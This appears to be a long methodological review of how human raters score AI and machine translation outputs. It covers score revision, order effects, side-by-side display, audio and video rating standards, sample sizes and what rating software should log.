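When raters reviewed their own work, they added about three to four marks for every one they deleted, so the second pass helped mainly by catching errors they had missed. That benefit could be just as large for the last output in a session as for the first. It differs from the benefit cited in the argument for revision, which is that raters can bring early scores into line with a later standard.

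To find out whether the revised marks were better, Riley and colleagues measured how often separate raters agreed on which of two translations was better, or that they were equal. When one rater had revised their own marks and the other had made only a single pass, agreement was 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher than when both had made a single pass. This is evidence of real improvement, because the rater who revised had not seen the other's marks, and becoming more set in their own habits would not have moved them closer to another rater.

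The gain is modest, though, and requires a second round of work. In three of the four matching comparisons, agreement rose more when a different rater did the second pass, as expected, since the revised marks then draw on two people's knowledge. For example, in one English–German comparison, agreement rose from 57.2% to 59.0% when raters revised their own marks and to 61.3% when they revised someone else's. A researcher who has time for a second pass should probably give it to someone new, unless the aim is to learn how one person's opinion develops.

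Raters can also leave mistakes in place on a second pass. Riley and colleagues planted false major errors in one document for each language pair. Raters left 12.8% of these unchanged in Chinese–English and 24.8% in English–German. A few raters account for much of this. The median rater kept 8.8% and 13.5%, while one English–German rater kept 78.8%. The false errors were added to the marks of the rater who had marked the most, so the test measures how much raters trust marks they are shown, not how much they stick to their own earlier judgments, a tendency that could be stronger.

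Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, measured accuracy more directly, but not on AI outputs. Crowd workers read film reviews and guessed each review's rating from 1 to 10. On a second pass, they saw an earlier rating and could keep or change it. The mean squared error fell from 2.43 to 2.00, so the typical error shrank from about 1.56 points to 1.41. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about mathematical reasoning also rose, from 83% to 88%.

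The cause of this improvement is uncertain for three reasons:

- No group of people rated the items again without seeing an earlier answer. The workers may simply have improved with practice, or benefited from reading each review twice.
- Some second passes started from another person's rating, so part of the gain may come from combining two opinions.
- The instructions described the earlier rating as another annotator's even when it was the worker's own. People may criticise a stranger's rating more freely than one they recognise as theirs.

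The experiment did include the missing comparison for language models. Five models rated the film reviews again, either from scratch or with their own first rating shown to them. Showing the first rating made all five less accurate, raising the squared error by 8% to 29%. A more neutral instruction reduced the harm without removing it, so part of the harm came from the original instruction to agree or disagree. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now several generations old, and newer ones may do better. But the fact that human raters can see their earlier scores is not a reason to show a model judge its own.

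### Early outputs get more chances

Under permitted revision, every later output is a possible reason to change an earlier score. The first of 20 outputs has 19 later ones that could prompt a change, the tenth has ten and the last has none. If each later output has a 3% chance of sending the rater back to a given earlier one, the chance that the rater revises output *k* out of *n* at least once is:

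*1 − 0.97ⁿ⁻ᵏ*

This is 44% for the first output, 26% for the tenth and zero for the twentieth.

Some of this inequality is desirable. The rater knew least when scoring the first output, so revision can improve that score the most. Revisiting early outputs more often does no harm if the rater only corrects misplaced scores.

The translation results suggest that revision does more than this. After raters had revised their own marks, translations had about 19% more marks in Chinese–English and 31% more in English–German. If two equally good translations each have ten marks after the first pass and the rater returns to only one of them, that one will end up with 12 or 13 marks and a worse score. If raters return mostly to early outputs, those outputs will look worse than late ones, and permitted revision will have replaced one position effect with another.

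This applies most clearly to ratings that count errors. With a single quality score, a rater who looks again could just as well notice merits they had missed, so the bias could be in either direction.

Forgetting may reduce the early outputs' advantage. Wang and Pananjady point out that revision requires judges to recall earlier candidates accurately and compare later ones with them. A rater who reaches the twentieth long report may remember the nineteenth well but the second hardly at all. Raters who revise from memory would then change recent scores most, even though early scores need more revision.

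Requiring raters to look at every output again, in a new random order, would avoid most of this. Each output would be viewed the same number of times, regardless of what the rater remembered or was willing to revisit. This would roughly double the rating time, so it suits short outputs better than reports or videos.

### Selective and strategic changes

A rater who revises one score may not revise others that need the same change. In the example, the rater lowered A from 70 to 60 after reading D, which tied A with C. But the rater had also scored C before reading D. If D had mentioned a drug interaction that both A and C left out, C should have lost points too. A and C would then be tied only because the rater revised A and not C.

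When a rater revises only some earlier scores, the final scores mix two standards, and a reader of the data can't tell which standard each score reflects. Locked scores may also reflect different standards early and late in the series, but a reader can at least estimate the standard from an output's position. With optional revision, the standard also depends on what the rater remembered, doubted or found convenient to change.

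Raters may also revise to get a result they want. Wang and Pananjady give the example of a competition judge who favours one candidate and lowers the scores of strong rivals who performed earlier. Locked scores make this harder, because the judge must score the rivals before knowing how good the favourite will be.

Raters of AI outputs usually have less reason to do this. Most have no stake in which system wins, and many studies hide the systems' names, as the video evaluation did by labelling its candidates A and B. Even then, some raters can probably still recognise a familiar chatbot by its style. Researchers should be more cautious when raters work for a company whose model is in the comparison.

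Raters may more often change earlier scores to make themselves look consistent. Platforms sometimes show an item twice to check raters' consistency. A rater who recognises the repeat has to remember the earlier score if scores are locked, but if revision is permitted, the rater can look up that score and copy it, or change it to match the new one. Raters could then pass the check by making their scores match, so a high rate of agreement would show little about how stable their judgment is.

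Even an honest and thorough revision has a cost if the study is about first impressions, because the final score no longer records one.

### Would permission to revise make first scores bolder?

Allowing revision could affect the first scores raters give, even if they never change them. In the calibration account of Unkelbach and Memmert, judges avoid extreme early grades to leave room on the scale for later performances. An extreme early grade doesn't commit them if they can change it later, so raters who know they can revise should give more extreme first scores.

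In the gymnastics experiment, 57% of judges who expected one performance gave an extreme grade, compared with 25% of those who expected eight. This gap suggests how large the effect could be. If a third group expected eight performances but knew they could change their grades later, close to 57% of them should give an extreme grade. Decision by sampling predicts no rise above 25%, because permission to revise doesn't change which examples a judge remembers.

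No published study seems to have tested this, for AI outputs or in any other field. *Extreme judgments depend on the expectation of following judgments* varied only how many performances judges expected. The conference trial doesn't test this either, because its reviewers did not know in advance that they would revise.

The prediction could fail even if the calibration account is broadly right. People who dislike inconsistency may dislike changing a grade as much as giving the same grade to unequal performances. Raters who expect revising to be a nuisance may avoid extreme early scores, just as they would if scores were locked. Permission to revise should therefore have the strongest effect when revising takes a single click.

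Permission to revise could also make first scores more extreme because raters who think of a score as provisional may put less effort into it, and careless scores vary more. To separate boldness from carelessness, researchers could use one excellent output and one poor one. If raters are bolder, the excellent output should get more top scores but no more bottom scores, and the poor one the reverse. If they are more careless, both outputs should get more scores at both ends.

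Such an experiment would require little work, since each person needs to rate only one output. If permission to revise raised the share of extreme scores from 25% to 57%, about 35 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the increase. An increase half as large would require about 130 people per group for the same chance.

The result would matter to anyone who locks scores to capture first impressions. If raters hold back when they can't revise, a locked score is milder than the rater's actual opinion. The first score given when revision is allowed would then be a more accurate record of the first impression, as long as the researchers save it before the rater changes it.

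## Showing outputs together instead of one at a time

Raters who are allowed to revise have to go back and find an earlier answer to compare it with the current one. A joint display shows both answers at once. Researchers who use this display deliberately give up isolated ratings because they expect the comparison to improve the scores more than the loss of independence harms them.

### Qualities that are hard to judge alone

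The classic experiment is about second-hand books rather than AI outputs. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine that they planned to spend between $10 and $50 on a music dictionary. Dictionary A had 10,000 entries and looked new. Dictionary B had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students priced both dictionaries, while others saw and priced only one.

According to the website Read the Sequences, students who saw only one of two dictionaries, A or B, offered an average of $24 for A or $20 for B. Students who saw both offered $19 for A and $27 for B. The difference between the separate prices could be due to chance (p = 0.1), but the change in preference between seeing one and seeing both was highly significant.

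Hsee's explanation is that most students don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. Students who saw one dictionary therefore priced it mainly by its cover, while those who saw both could tell that B had twice as many entries.

If this is right, telling people what range to expect should work as well as showing them a second option. Hsee tested this with two CD players. One held 5 discs and had 0.003% distortion, and the other held 20 discs and had 0.01% distortion. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average prices:

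| | Low distortion, 5 discs | High distortion, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|
| Seen together | $228 | $204 |
| Seen alone | $212 | $256 |
| Seen together, range of distortion given | $222 | $186 |
| Seen alone, range of distortion given | $222 | $177 |

Once students knew that distortion usually runs from 0.002% to 0.012%, they preferred the same player whether they saw one or both.

Raters of AI outputs probably face the same problem. A typo in a chatbot's answer is like the torn cover, because anyone can recognize it as a fault. Completeness, like the number of entries, is harder to judge without a comparison. A rater who reads only answer A may not notice that it leaves out a drug interaction, but the omission is obvious next to answer D, which mentions it. Raters who see one answer at a time may therefore give too much weight to polish and too little to content, at least when they don't know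 the subject well.

A related result suggests that raters who see one output at a time could also penalise longer answers unfairly. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued a set of 24 intact pieces more than a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets valued the larger one more. Similarly, an answer with several extra useful points and one weak paragraph might score below a shorter answer that lacks both. The analogy is imperfect because an owner can throw away a broken plate, but a reader may believe a false claim.

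Comparison doesn't always lead to a better judgment, though. In an experiment by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White, which Hsee and colleagues describe, people considered ways to settle a dispute with a neighbour. When they saw two settlements together, 75% preferred $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour to $500 each. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. Neither preference is a mistake. A small difference that raters notice only when they see chatbot answers side by side may not matter to a user who will read only one.

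Rating a series one output at a time falls between judging each output alone and judging them all together. Hsee and colleagues point out that people who judge options in turn may remember the earlier ones and compare. Showing the outputs together makes that comparison less dependent on memory.

### Two translations side by side

In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators evaluate machine translations of news in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, or only choosing the better of two shown side by side. The same three translators judged each translation in all three ways.

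The table shows how well translators agreed on whether one of two translations was better or the two were equal. The measure is again Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| | One at a time, marking errors | Side by side, marking errors | Side by side, choosing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| English to German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |

Translators agreed more when they saw translations together, but agreement stayed low. For English to German, nearly all of the gain depended on also marking errors. Translators who only chose a winner agreed hardly more than those who saw one translation at a time, though choosing cost about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time.

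Joint display probably helps because it prevents false differences. Suppose two translations contain the same wrong name. A translator who sees them separately may mark the error in only one, which makes the other look better. A translator who sees them side by side is more likely to mark both errors. Consistent with this, ties rose under joint display from 7.4% to 16.6% for Chinese to English and from 6.9% to 11.5% for English to German.

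Song and colleagues also measured directly how often translators marked a shared error in the same place in both translations:

| | One at a time | Side-by-side procedure | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English, systems shown together | 26.8% | 67.5% | 40.7 |
| Chinese to English, systems not shown together | 26.8% | 46.9% | 20.1 |
| English to German, systems shown together | 45.1% | 78.7% | 33.6 |
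| English to German, systems not shown together | 45.6% | 63.5% | 17.9 |

Consistency improved even between systems whose translations never appeared together on screen. Song and colleagues suggest that side-by-side work gave the translators clearer internal standards. But the translators rated translations one at a time in 2023 and side by side in 2024, so another year of practice and having already seen these translations could also have made them more consistent.

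Practice should have helped all the systems about equally, so we can estimate the effect of joint display by subtracting the gain of the systems that did not share a screen. This leaves about 21 points for Chinese to English and 16 for English to German. The estimate is cautious because it counts any sharpening of standards as practice, but the effect is still large.

### Up to four translations on a screen

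Zouhar and colleagues avoided the gap in time by testing all their conditions in one study. Professional translators rated Japanese translations of 38 English documents, which included news, screenshots of social media posts and short narrated videos. Each document had ten translations, nine by machine and one by a person, plus two duplicates to check consistency. Each screen showed one, two, three or four of these twelve versions, depending on the condition.

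On each screen, translators marked minor and major errors and scored every translation from 0 to 100 in steps of five. Each part of the scale had a written description. In every condition, translators could return to earlier screens and change their answers.

The table gives the main results. Disagreement is the average difference in points between two scores for the same translation. The last two rows are calculated from each system's published average score.

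| Translations per screen | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per segment | 77.8 | 55.4 | 53.7 | 59.3 |
| Errors marked per segment | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Seconds per marked error | 40.5 | 42.2 | 35.3 | 38.2 |
| Disagreement between translators | 20.0 | 19.0 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| Disagreement with own earlier score | 9.7 | 14.1 | 10.5 | 8.4 |
| Average score | 72.9 | 79.7 | 76.9 | 76.8 |
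| Gap between best and worst system | 22.4 | 17.5 | 18.7 | 16.5 |

Showing three translations instead of one cut the time per segment by 31%. The obvious reason is that translators read the source text once per screen instead of once per translation. Suppose reading the source takes *r* seconds and judging each translation takes *t*. The time per segment with *k* translations on a screen is then:

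*t + r/k*

The first two columns fit *r* = 44.8 and *t* = 33. With these values, the formula predicts 47.9 seconds with three translations and 44.2 with four, but the actual times were 53.7 and 59.3. Comparing more translations therefore seems to take extra effort, which cancels the saving from shared reading. Of six translators, two said they could handle at most two translations at once, three said three, and one said four.

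The saving also varied by material. With three translations on a screen, the time per segment fell from 81.1 to 43.0 seconds for news but did not fall for social media posts (55.4 against 55.7).

Part of the time saved may come from less thorough work, since translators marked 1.5 errors per segment instead of 1.9, and the time per marked error fell by only 13%. But some of the errors they marked in single translations may have been matters of taste that they dropped once they saw the alternatives. For Chinese to English, however, Song and colleagues found that translators marked more major accuracy errors when they saw translations side by side. Planting known errors in the translations would show whether translators miss more of them when they see several translations at once.

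A translation shown next to a stronger one scored an estimated 0.2 to 1.4 points lower, depending on the number of translations and the method of calculation. The average loss of half a point is small compared with the 18.7-point gap between the best and worst systems, but not compared with the 0.8-point gap between Claude 4 and Command A, a translation model from Cohere. Choosing the neighbouring translations at random spreads the effect across systems, whereas always showing a new model's output next to the strongest competitor's would put the new model at a disadvantage.

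### Do smaller gaps mean better scores?

When three translations shared a screen, the scores of two translations on the same screen differed by 12.9 points on average, and those of translations on different screens by 17.8. When each translation had its own screen, the average difference was 22.2 points. Zouhar and colleagues interpret the smaller differences as a sign of greater consistency.

This is plausible because a translator may be stricter on one screen than on the next, perhaps from tiredness. That difference adds to the gap between scores for translations on different screens but cancels out when the translations share a screen. But the gaps would also shrink if translators pulled the scores on a screen towards each other (assimilation). A general rise in scores would shrink them too, because good translations have less room to rise than poor ones.

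Three other results help to choose between these explanations:

- If translators had become more consistent, their two scores for a duplicate should also have moved closer. They did not clearly do so: the average difference was 9.7 points with one translation per screen and 10.5 with three.
- Assimilation should raise a translation's score when its neighbour is stronger. The score fell slightly instead.
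- Every system scored higher with three translations on the screen than with one, and the weakest gained 6.5 points while the strongest gained 2.8. This fits a general rise in scores, although differences between the translators or documents in each condition could have contributed.

Greater leniency therefore explains at least as much as greater consistency, and it may also explain some of the better agreement between translators. With three translations per screen, their disagreement fell by 15%, while the gap between the best and worst systems fell by 17%. If all score differences shrink together, translators disagree by fewer points without getting better at identifying the best translation.

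Showing three translations per screen instead of one only slightly improved a measure that ignores the size of the gaps. Zouhar and colleagues ranked the systems on random parts of the data and compared each result with the full ranking. The average correlation was 0.802 with one translation and 0.813 with three. The case for showing three translations is therefore stronger on cost than on quality.

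They also claim to avoid order effects by shuffling the documents and letting translators change earlier answers. Shuffling stops an order effect from favouring one system, but the effect remains in individual scores. All the main conditions permitted revision, so even if order effects were absent, the experiment could not show whether revision had removed them.

A first step would be to count how many scores translators changed, and by how much. If they changed almost none, revision can't have reduced order effects much. If they changed many, a group with locked scores would still be needed to find out whether the changes reduced order effects, and whether translators move early scores far enough when they revise.

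### What speech and video testing can add

Engineers who test audio and video have used both locked and revisable scoring for years. In absolute category rating (ACR), people watch or hear one clip at a time and score it, usually on a five-point scale from "bad" to "excellent". In MUSHRA, an audio testing method, listeners can switch between all the versions of a recording and adjust their scores until they move on. *Macedonian Speech Synthesis for Assistive Technology Applications* (2022) describes the usual MUSHRA test as including a labelled reference, a hidden copy of it, and deliberately poor versions that anchor the lower part of the scale.

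SAMVIQ applies a similar idea to video. *Methodology for the subjective assessment of video quality in multimedia applications* (2007), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, sets out the procedure. Viewers have a button for each version of a scene. They must watch a version in full before first scoring it, but can then replay it, compare it with others and change the score. ITU withdrew that document in 2020 but included SAMVIQ in *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2023).

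It is tempting to treat a comparison of ACR with SAMVIQ as a test of permitted revision. But the methods differ in too many other ways:

| | ACR | MUSHRA | SAMVIQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions available at once | One | All | All, played one at a time |
| Can raters change scores? | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
| Can raters replay clips? | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
| Labelled reference | No | Yes | Yes |
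| Hidden reference | Optional | Yes | Yes |
| Usual scale | 5 points | 0 to 100 | 0 to 100 |

ITU reports that labelling the reference in itself influences about 30% of viewers, who give it 100 when it is labelled but score the identical hidden copy very differently.

The most informative direct comparison used 3D models in virtual reality, not AI outputs. *Comparison of Subjective Methods for Quality Assessment* found that SAMVIQ and DSIS were both more accurate than ACR with a hidden reference. DSIS, which shows viewers the original and one degraded version, reached the highest accuracy in the shortest time. Accuracy here means the share of pairs that can be distinguished by their scores, as Pinson explains in *The Precision and Repeatability of Media Quality Comparisons*.

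DSIS has a visible reference but doesn't ask viewers to score and revise a whole set. Its success suggests that much of SAMVIQ's advantage over ACR comes from the reference. If so, much of that advantage would not carry over to rating chatbots, because an open-ended question has no original answer to show.

Rating methods can also disagree because some show viewers a reference and others don't. *A crowdsourcing approach to video quality assessment* (2022) compared ACR with two methods that show clips in pairs. Average scores correlated at 0.92 to 0.98, but some rankings differed greatly, such as when compression had changed a clip's colours. A viewer who never sees the original can't know that the colours are wrong, just as Hsee's students couldn't tell whether 10,000 entries was a lot.

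Reviews of the field differ on how SAMVIQ compares with ACR. *Quality Assessment of DIBR-synthesized views* (2019) describes SAMVIQ as much more accurate for the same number of viewers, while *Video Quality Assessment for Resolution Cross-Over in Live Sports* (2025) describes the two methods' results as comparable. Both descriptions can be true if the methods rank clips similarly but SAMVIQ scores vary less between viewers.

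A faster method can make up for some of that variation by collecting more ratings in the same time. The uncertainty of an average falls with the square root of the number of raters, so a method that takes 50% longer per clip needs scores with about 18% less spread to be as precise in the same total rating time. Pinson notes that two earlier comparisons of methods recommended ACR. *Comparative Study of Subjective Video Quality Assessment Test Methods in Crowdsourcing* (2025) also describes ACR as generally the cheapest and quickest choice, though its review cites work in which DSIS gave more precise scores for poor-quality video.

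*ODAQ* (2024), a set of MUSHRA ratings of processed audio, reports that listeners tend to avoid the ends of the scale even when they can hear every version and revise their ratings. Caution about outputs still to come therefore can't be the whole explanation. Despite shared anchors, average scores for the poor versions were about 6 to 12 points higher at the United States laboratories than at the German ones.

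For synthetic speech, "MUSHRA" can also refer to a different procedure. *Comprehensive evaluation of statistical speech waveform synthesis* (2018) left out the low anchor, because no version was certain to be worse than every system in the test, and did not require listeners to give any version 100. Without fixed points at either end of the scale, the meaning of a score depends more on the other systems in the test.

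### How the other systems change the score

Listeners tend to use the whole rating scale however good or bad the samples are, which is called range-equalising bias. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) measured it with AI outputs in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*. In an older test, listeners had rated 187 sources of speech, mostly synthesis systems, one sample at a time on a five-point scale. Cooper and Yamagishi ran four new tests using only the best 93, 46, 23 and 11 of those sources, respectively.

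The worst of the final 11 systems scored 1.28 points lower than in the original test. None of the 11 received a 1 in the original test, but many of their samples did in the new one. The range formula predicts this when the poor systems are removed. Chance in the original ratings is unlikely to explain such a large drop, because each system had 304 ratings.

But listeners stretched their scores just part of the way. They still gave high scores more often than low ones, so they kept some sense of absolute quality. The largest increase for any system was only 0.15 points.

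The narrower test also separated similar systems better. Among the top 11 systems, the number of significantly different pairs rose from 2 to 25, out of 55. This may overstate the gain, because only 24 listeners supplied the 384 ratings of each system in the smallest test, and ratings from one listener are not independent. But the 12% test, with twice as many listeners, also produced 25 significantly different pairs.

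These listeners heard one sample at a time, yet their scores still depended on the other systems in the test. Presenting samples together does not prevent this either. Cooper and Yamagishi cite an experiment in which MUSHRA scores shifted with the mix of good and bad samples even though the anchors stayed the same. They regard comparing just two systems as the extreme case of narrowing the range.

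Comparing scores across studies is risky. Tacotron 2, a speech synthesiser, scored 4.53 in 2018, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in 2022. Cooper and Yamagishi caution that the listeners, sentences and scales differed, but better competing systems in the later tests could account for part of the fall. To find out whether a new system beats Tacotron 2, a researcher should therefore have the same raters score both alongside the same other systems, instead of comparing the new score with the published 4.53.

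## Ordering, recording and analysing the ratings

Raters will compare each output with the ones they have already seen, whatever their instructions. Researchers can still control which outputs come earlier and save enough data to check how much the order mattered.

### One order for everyone, or a new one for each rater

Suppose 50 raters score four chatbots' answers to 100 questions. The researchers could show chatbot A's answer first every time, shuffle the answers once and show them to every rater in the same order, or shuffle them separately for each rater.

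| Order | Average score of a single answer | Average score of a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| A always first | Biased | Biased |
| One shuffled order for all raters | Biased | Nearly unbiased over many questions |
| New shuffled order for each rater | Nearly unbiased over many raters | Nearly unbiased |

Suppose order effects typically move an answer's score by 3 points, up or down. If all raters follow one shuffled list, a single answer's average score stays about 3 points off however many raters there are, as Mathur and colleagues found for translations. With the same list, a chatbot's average over 100 answers is off by only about 3/√100 = 0.3 points. If each of 50 raters gets a new order instead, a single answer's average is off by about 3/√50 = 0.4 points.

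One shuffled list shared by all raters is therefore good enough for choosing a chatbot, but not for judging individual answers. Software can shuffle the list separately for each rater with almost no effort, so there is rarely a reason to use a shared list.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had experienced workers rate five language models' answers to a task from their own occupation on a scale from 1 to 9. Workers gave the first 12,640 ratings in a fixed order and the next 48,205 in random orders. The main question was how much less often workers would accept an answer without edits when the task was longer.

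A tenfold increase in task length lowered the log odds of acceptance by 0.361 in the fixed-order data and by 0.243 in the random-order data. Starting from an acceptance rate of 60%, these are drops of about 9 and 6 percentage points. Mertens and colleagues say that the fixed order does not meaningfully change their results, which is fair, because their main claim is that the decline is gentle and both figures support it.

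The two slopes differ by about three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But order may not be the cause, because the fixed-order ratings all came from an earlier wave of the survey, with different participants and tasks. Randomly assigning participants to the two kinds of order would have settled this.

Mertens and colleagues also tried to correct the fixed-order ratings with position effects estimated from the fixed-order wave, which moved the slope for all the data only from −0.269 to −0.263. If a fixed order puts some models early more often than others, such estimates mix the effect of position with the quality of the models. Position effects estimated from the random-order wave would be safer to use.

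### Four orders that balance each other

Random orders can be uneven when there are few raters. With eight raters and four outputs, output A has a 10% chance of never coming first. Researchers can avoid this by using a balanced set of orders, such as ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB, and giving each order to a quarter of the raters.

| Output | Comes first in | Follows A in | Follows B in | Follows C in | Follows D in |
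|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ABDC | – | CDBA | BCAD | DACB |
| B | BCAD | ABDC | – | DACB | CDBA |
| C | CDBA | DACB | BCAD | – | ABDC |
| D | DACB | BCAD | ABDC | CDBA | – |

Each output directly follows every other output once. It also appears once in each position, so an effect of position alone adds the same amount to all four averages and cancels when we compare them.

Carry-over doesn't cancel completely, because no output ever follows itself. The best output never has to follow the best output, but the other three do. Suppose a share *b* of the previous output's quality carries over to the next score, with *b* positive for assimilation and negative for contrast. The gap between the average scores of any two outputs is then:

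*true gap × (1 − b/4)*

With *b* = 0.1, a 10-point gap shrinks to 9.75 points, and with *b* = −0.1 it grows to 10.25. The ranking stays the same, and the distortion is small enough to ignore in most studies.

This calculation assumes that carry-over is equally strong throughout the session. In the balanced set, A follows B only at the end of an order, in CDBA, while B follows A only at the start, in ABDC. If carry-over fades as raters gain experience, it will affect these two pairs by different amounts. With enough raters, using all 24 possible orders is better. Five outputs, as in the study of work tasks, need ten orders under the standard construction, because a single set of five orders can't balance both position and predecessor.

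Balancing works less well when raters choose between two outputs instead of scoring them. *OSCAR* (2026), which covers rankings from pairwise judgments, shows that a judge who favours the first position looks less sensitive to quality than they are, even if each order is used in half the comparisons. For nearly equal outputs, measured sensitivity shrinks by a factor of 1 − *D*², where *D* is the judge's net preference for the first position. If a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 75% of the time and the second 25%, *D* is 0.5 and measured sensitivity falls by a quarter.

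The loss arises because a choice has only two possible results, so a bias toward the first answer has no effect on a judge who would have chosen it anyway. On a 100-point scale, reversing the order exactly cancels three extra points for the first answer, unless the score is already near the top.

### What isolated ratings cost

Isolated ratings avoid carry-over altogether, but they require many more raters. Suppose researchers want to detect a 5-point difference between two answers, with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level. Raters' harshness varies with a standard deviation of 15 points. Each score also varies for reasons specific to that rater and answer, with a standard deviation of another 15 points.

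If each rater scores both answers, a harsh rater is harsh to both, so harshness cancels out of the difference. Only the residual variation remains, once for each answer:

*raters = 2.8² × (15² + 15²) / 5² ≈ 141*

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% level, and 0.84, for 80% power. If each rater scores only one answer, harshness stays in every score. The variance of a single score is 15² + 15² = 450, and each answer needs its own group:

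*raters per answer = 2.8² × (450 + 450) / 5² ≈ 282*

Isolated ratings need about 564 raters, four times as many as when each rater scores both answers, but only twice as many scores (564 against 282). They cost about twice as much if most of the budget goes on reading the answers, and about four times as much if most of it goes on recruiting and training raters. With four answers, isolated ratings need about 1,128 raters, against about 141 when each rater scores all four.

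These figures assume that:

- half the raters who score both answers see them in each order, so that position effects cancel;
- seeing one answer doesn't change the true difference between the two, or make scores more or less variable;
- the question is about these two answers, not about two chatbots in general, which would require many questions;
- raters work independently and none drop out.

The total variation in the example, √450 or about 21 points, is realistic for translations. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) analysed crowd ratings from the annual machine translation conference, WMT, on a scale from 0 to 100. Single scores had a standard deviation of 28 to 30 points, partly because of real differences between translations. Repeated judgments of the same translation had a standard deviation of about 18 to 23 points, depending on the year.

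The share of this variation that comes from differences in harshness matters more. If raters differed in harshness by only 5 points and the total variation stayed the same, the study in which each rater scores both answers would need about 267 people instead of 141, while the isolated study would still need 564. Isolated ratings therefore require fewer extra people when raters use the scale similarly but disagree about individual answers.

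### Recovering a ranking from locked scores

Many evaluations have only one or two raters per output, which is too few for order effects to average out. Wang and Pananjady propose correcting each rater's scores instead. They tested this with circles rather than AI outputs. Online workers saw five or ten circles one at a time and estimated each one's size rank in the whole set, on a ten-step scale from the smallest tenth to the largest. Workers earned a bonus for accuracy and could not change a score after submitting it.

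In the first experiment, 240 workers judged five circles, with two workers for each of the 120 possible orders. The two smallest circles scored lower when they appeared later, and the largest scored slightly higher. This matches the calibration pattern from oral exams, but the circle task has a right answer.

The second experiment tested whether the circles workers saw first affected how they used the rating scale later. One group of 25 workers saw five small circles and then five large ones, while another 25 saw the same five large circles twice. In the second half, workers who had started with small circles rated the large ones 8.99 out of 10 on average, while those who had started with large circles rated them 6.78.

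The third experiment is the most relevant to permitted revision. Fifty workers saw the smallest of five circles first, then the three largest, then the second smallest. When asked at the end, 25 correctly remembered that the last circle was larger than the first, but 16 of those 25 had given scores that contradicted this. They remembered the first circle but had scored it before they knew the range of sizes. Revision could have helped these workers, although the researchers' question may have drawn their attention to a conflict they would otherwise have missed.

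To correct scores, Wang and Pananjady assume that, without noise, the item at position *t* scores *r*/(*t* + 1), where *r* is its rank among the first *t* items (1 for the worst). They prove that if all orders are equally likely, this score is the rater's best guess, by squared error, of the item's final rank as a fraction of the whole set.

Suppose a rater sees the worst of three answers, then the best, then the middle one:

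| Position | Answer | Rank so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worst | 1 of 1 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| 2 | Best | 2 of 2 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 3 | Middle | 2 of 3 | 2/4 = 0.50 |

The worst answer and the middle one get the same score, even though the rater made no mistakes. The correction turns each score back into a rank and inserts the answers into a list one by one. The first answer starts the list. The second has rank 2, so it goes above the first. At position 3, the possible scores are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, so 0.50 means rank 2, and the third answer goes between the other two. The ranks 1, 2, 2 therefore recover the true order.

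Noise makes this harder. At position 3, a score can be off by up to 0.125 before it gives the wrong rank. At position 20, the limit is 0.024, or about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Human scores usually vary by far more than that. A mistake at position 20 may shift an answer by only a place or two, but such mistakes will be common.

When there are enough raters, giving each one a new order solves the problem more simply. Under the same model, averaging over all six orders of three answers gives 0.36 for the worst, 0.50 for the middle one and 0.64 for the best. The ranking is right without any adjustment, though the scores are closer together than if every rater had known the full range. A chatbot's answers can be shown in any number of orders, whereas a sports contest has to use one order because each athlete performs once.

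The correction had mixed results on the circle data. In the first experiment, which used every order equally often, it over-corrected and did worse than ranking the circles by their raw scores. In the second, it helped only after the researchers allowed for workers' prior knowledge by treating each worker as if they had already seen five or ten other circles. The more prior knowledge the method assumes, the less it changes the raw ranking. In the third, where the researchers had chosen an order likely to mislead, the correction did better than the raw scores.

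Raters of chatbot answers usually have plenty of prior knowledge, but researchers don't know how much. The model also leaves out anchoring on earlier scores. Wang and Pananjady recommend using the correction to flag doubtful cases, not to replace the raw scores, and this seems right for AI outputs too. The correction should use only first scores, because a revised score also depends on outputs the rater saw later.

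### What to record

If the software overwrites output A's score of 70 with 60, nobody can later find out what the rater first thought. A useful log keeps both scores, the time of the change and the last output the rater opened before changing the score.

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| First score | What did the rater think before seeing any later output? |
| Final score | How does the output compare with the whole set, in this rater's view? |
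| Time of each change, and the last output opened | Did a later output prompt the change, or was it a slip? |
| Each time the rater reopened an output | Did the rater reconsider an unchanged score, or never return to it? |
| Order of outputs for each rater | How much do scores depend on position and on the previous output? |

The log needs a rule for what counts as a first score, because otherwise corrected misclicks would make raters look indecisive. A sensible rule is to use the score that stands when the rater opens the next output. If someone clicks 7 instead of 70 and corrects it two seconds later, the first score is 70 and the correction doesn't count as a revision.

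If the log records visits as well as score changes, researchers can distinguish a rater who reopened output A, reread it and confirmed its score of 70 from one who never went back and may have forgotten about it. They can also check whether raters mostly revisit early outputs, and whether those outputs lose points as a result.

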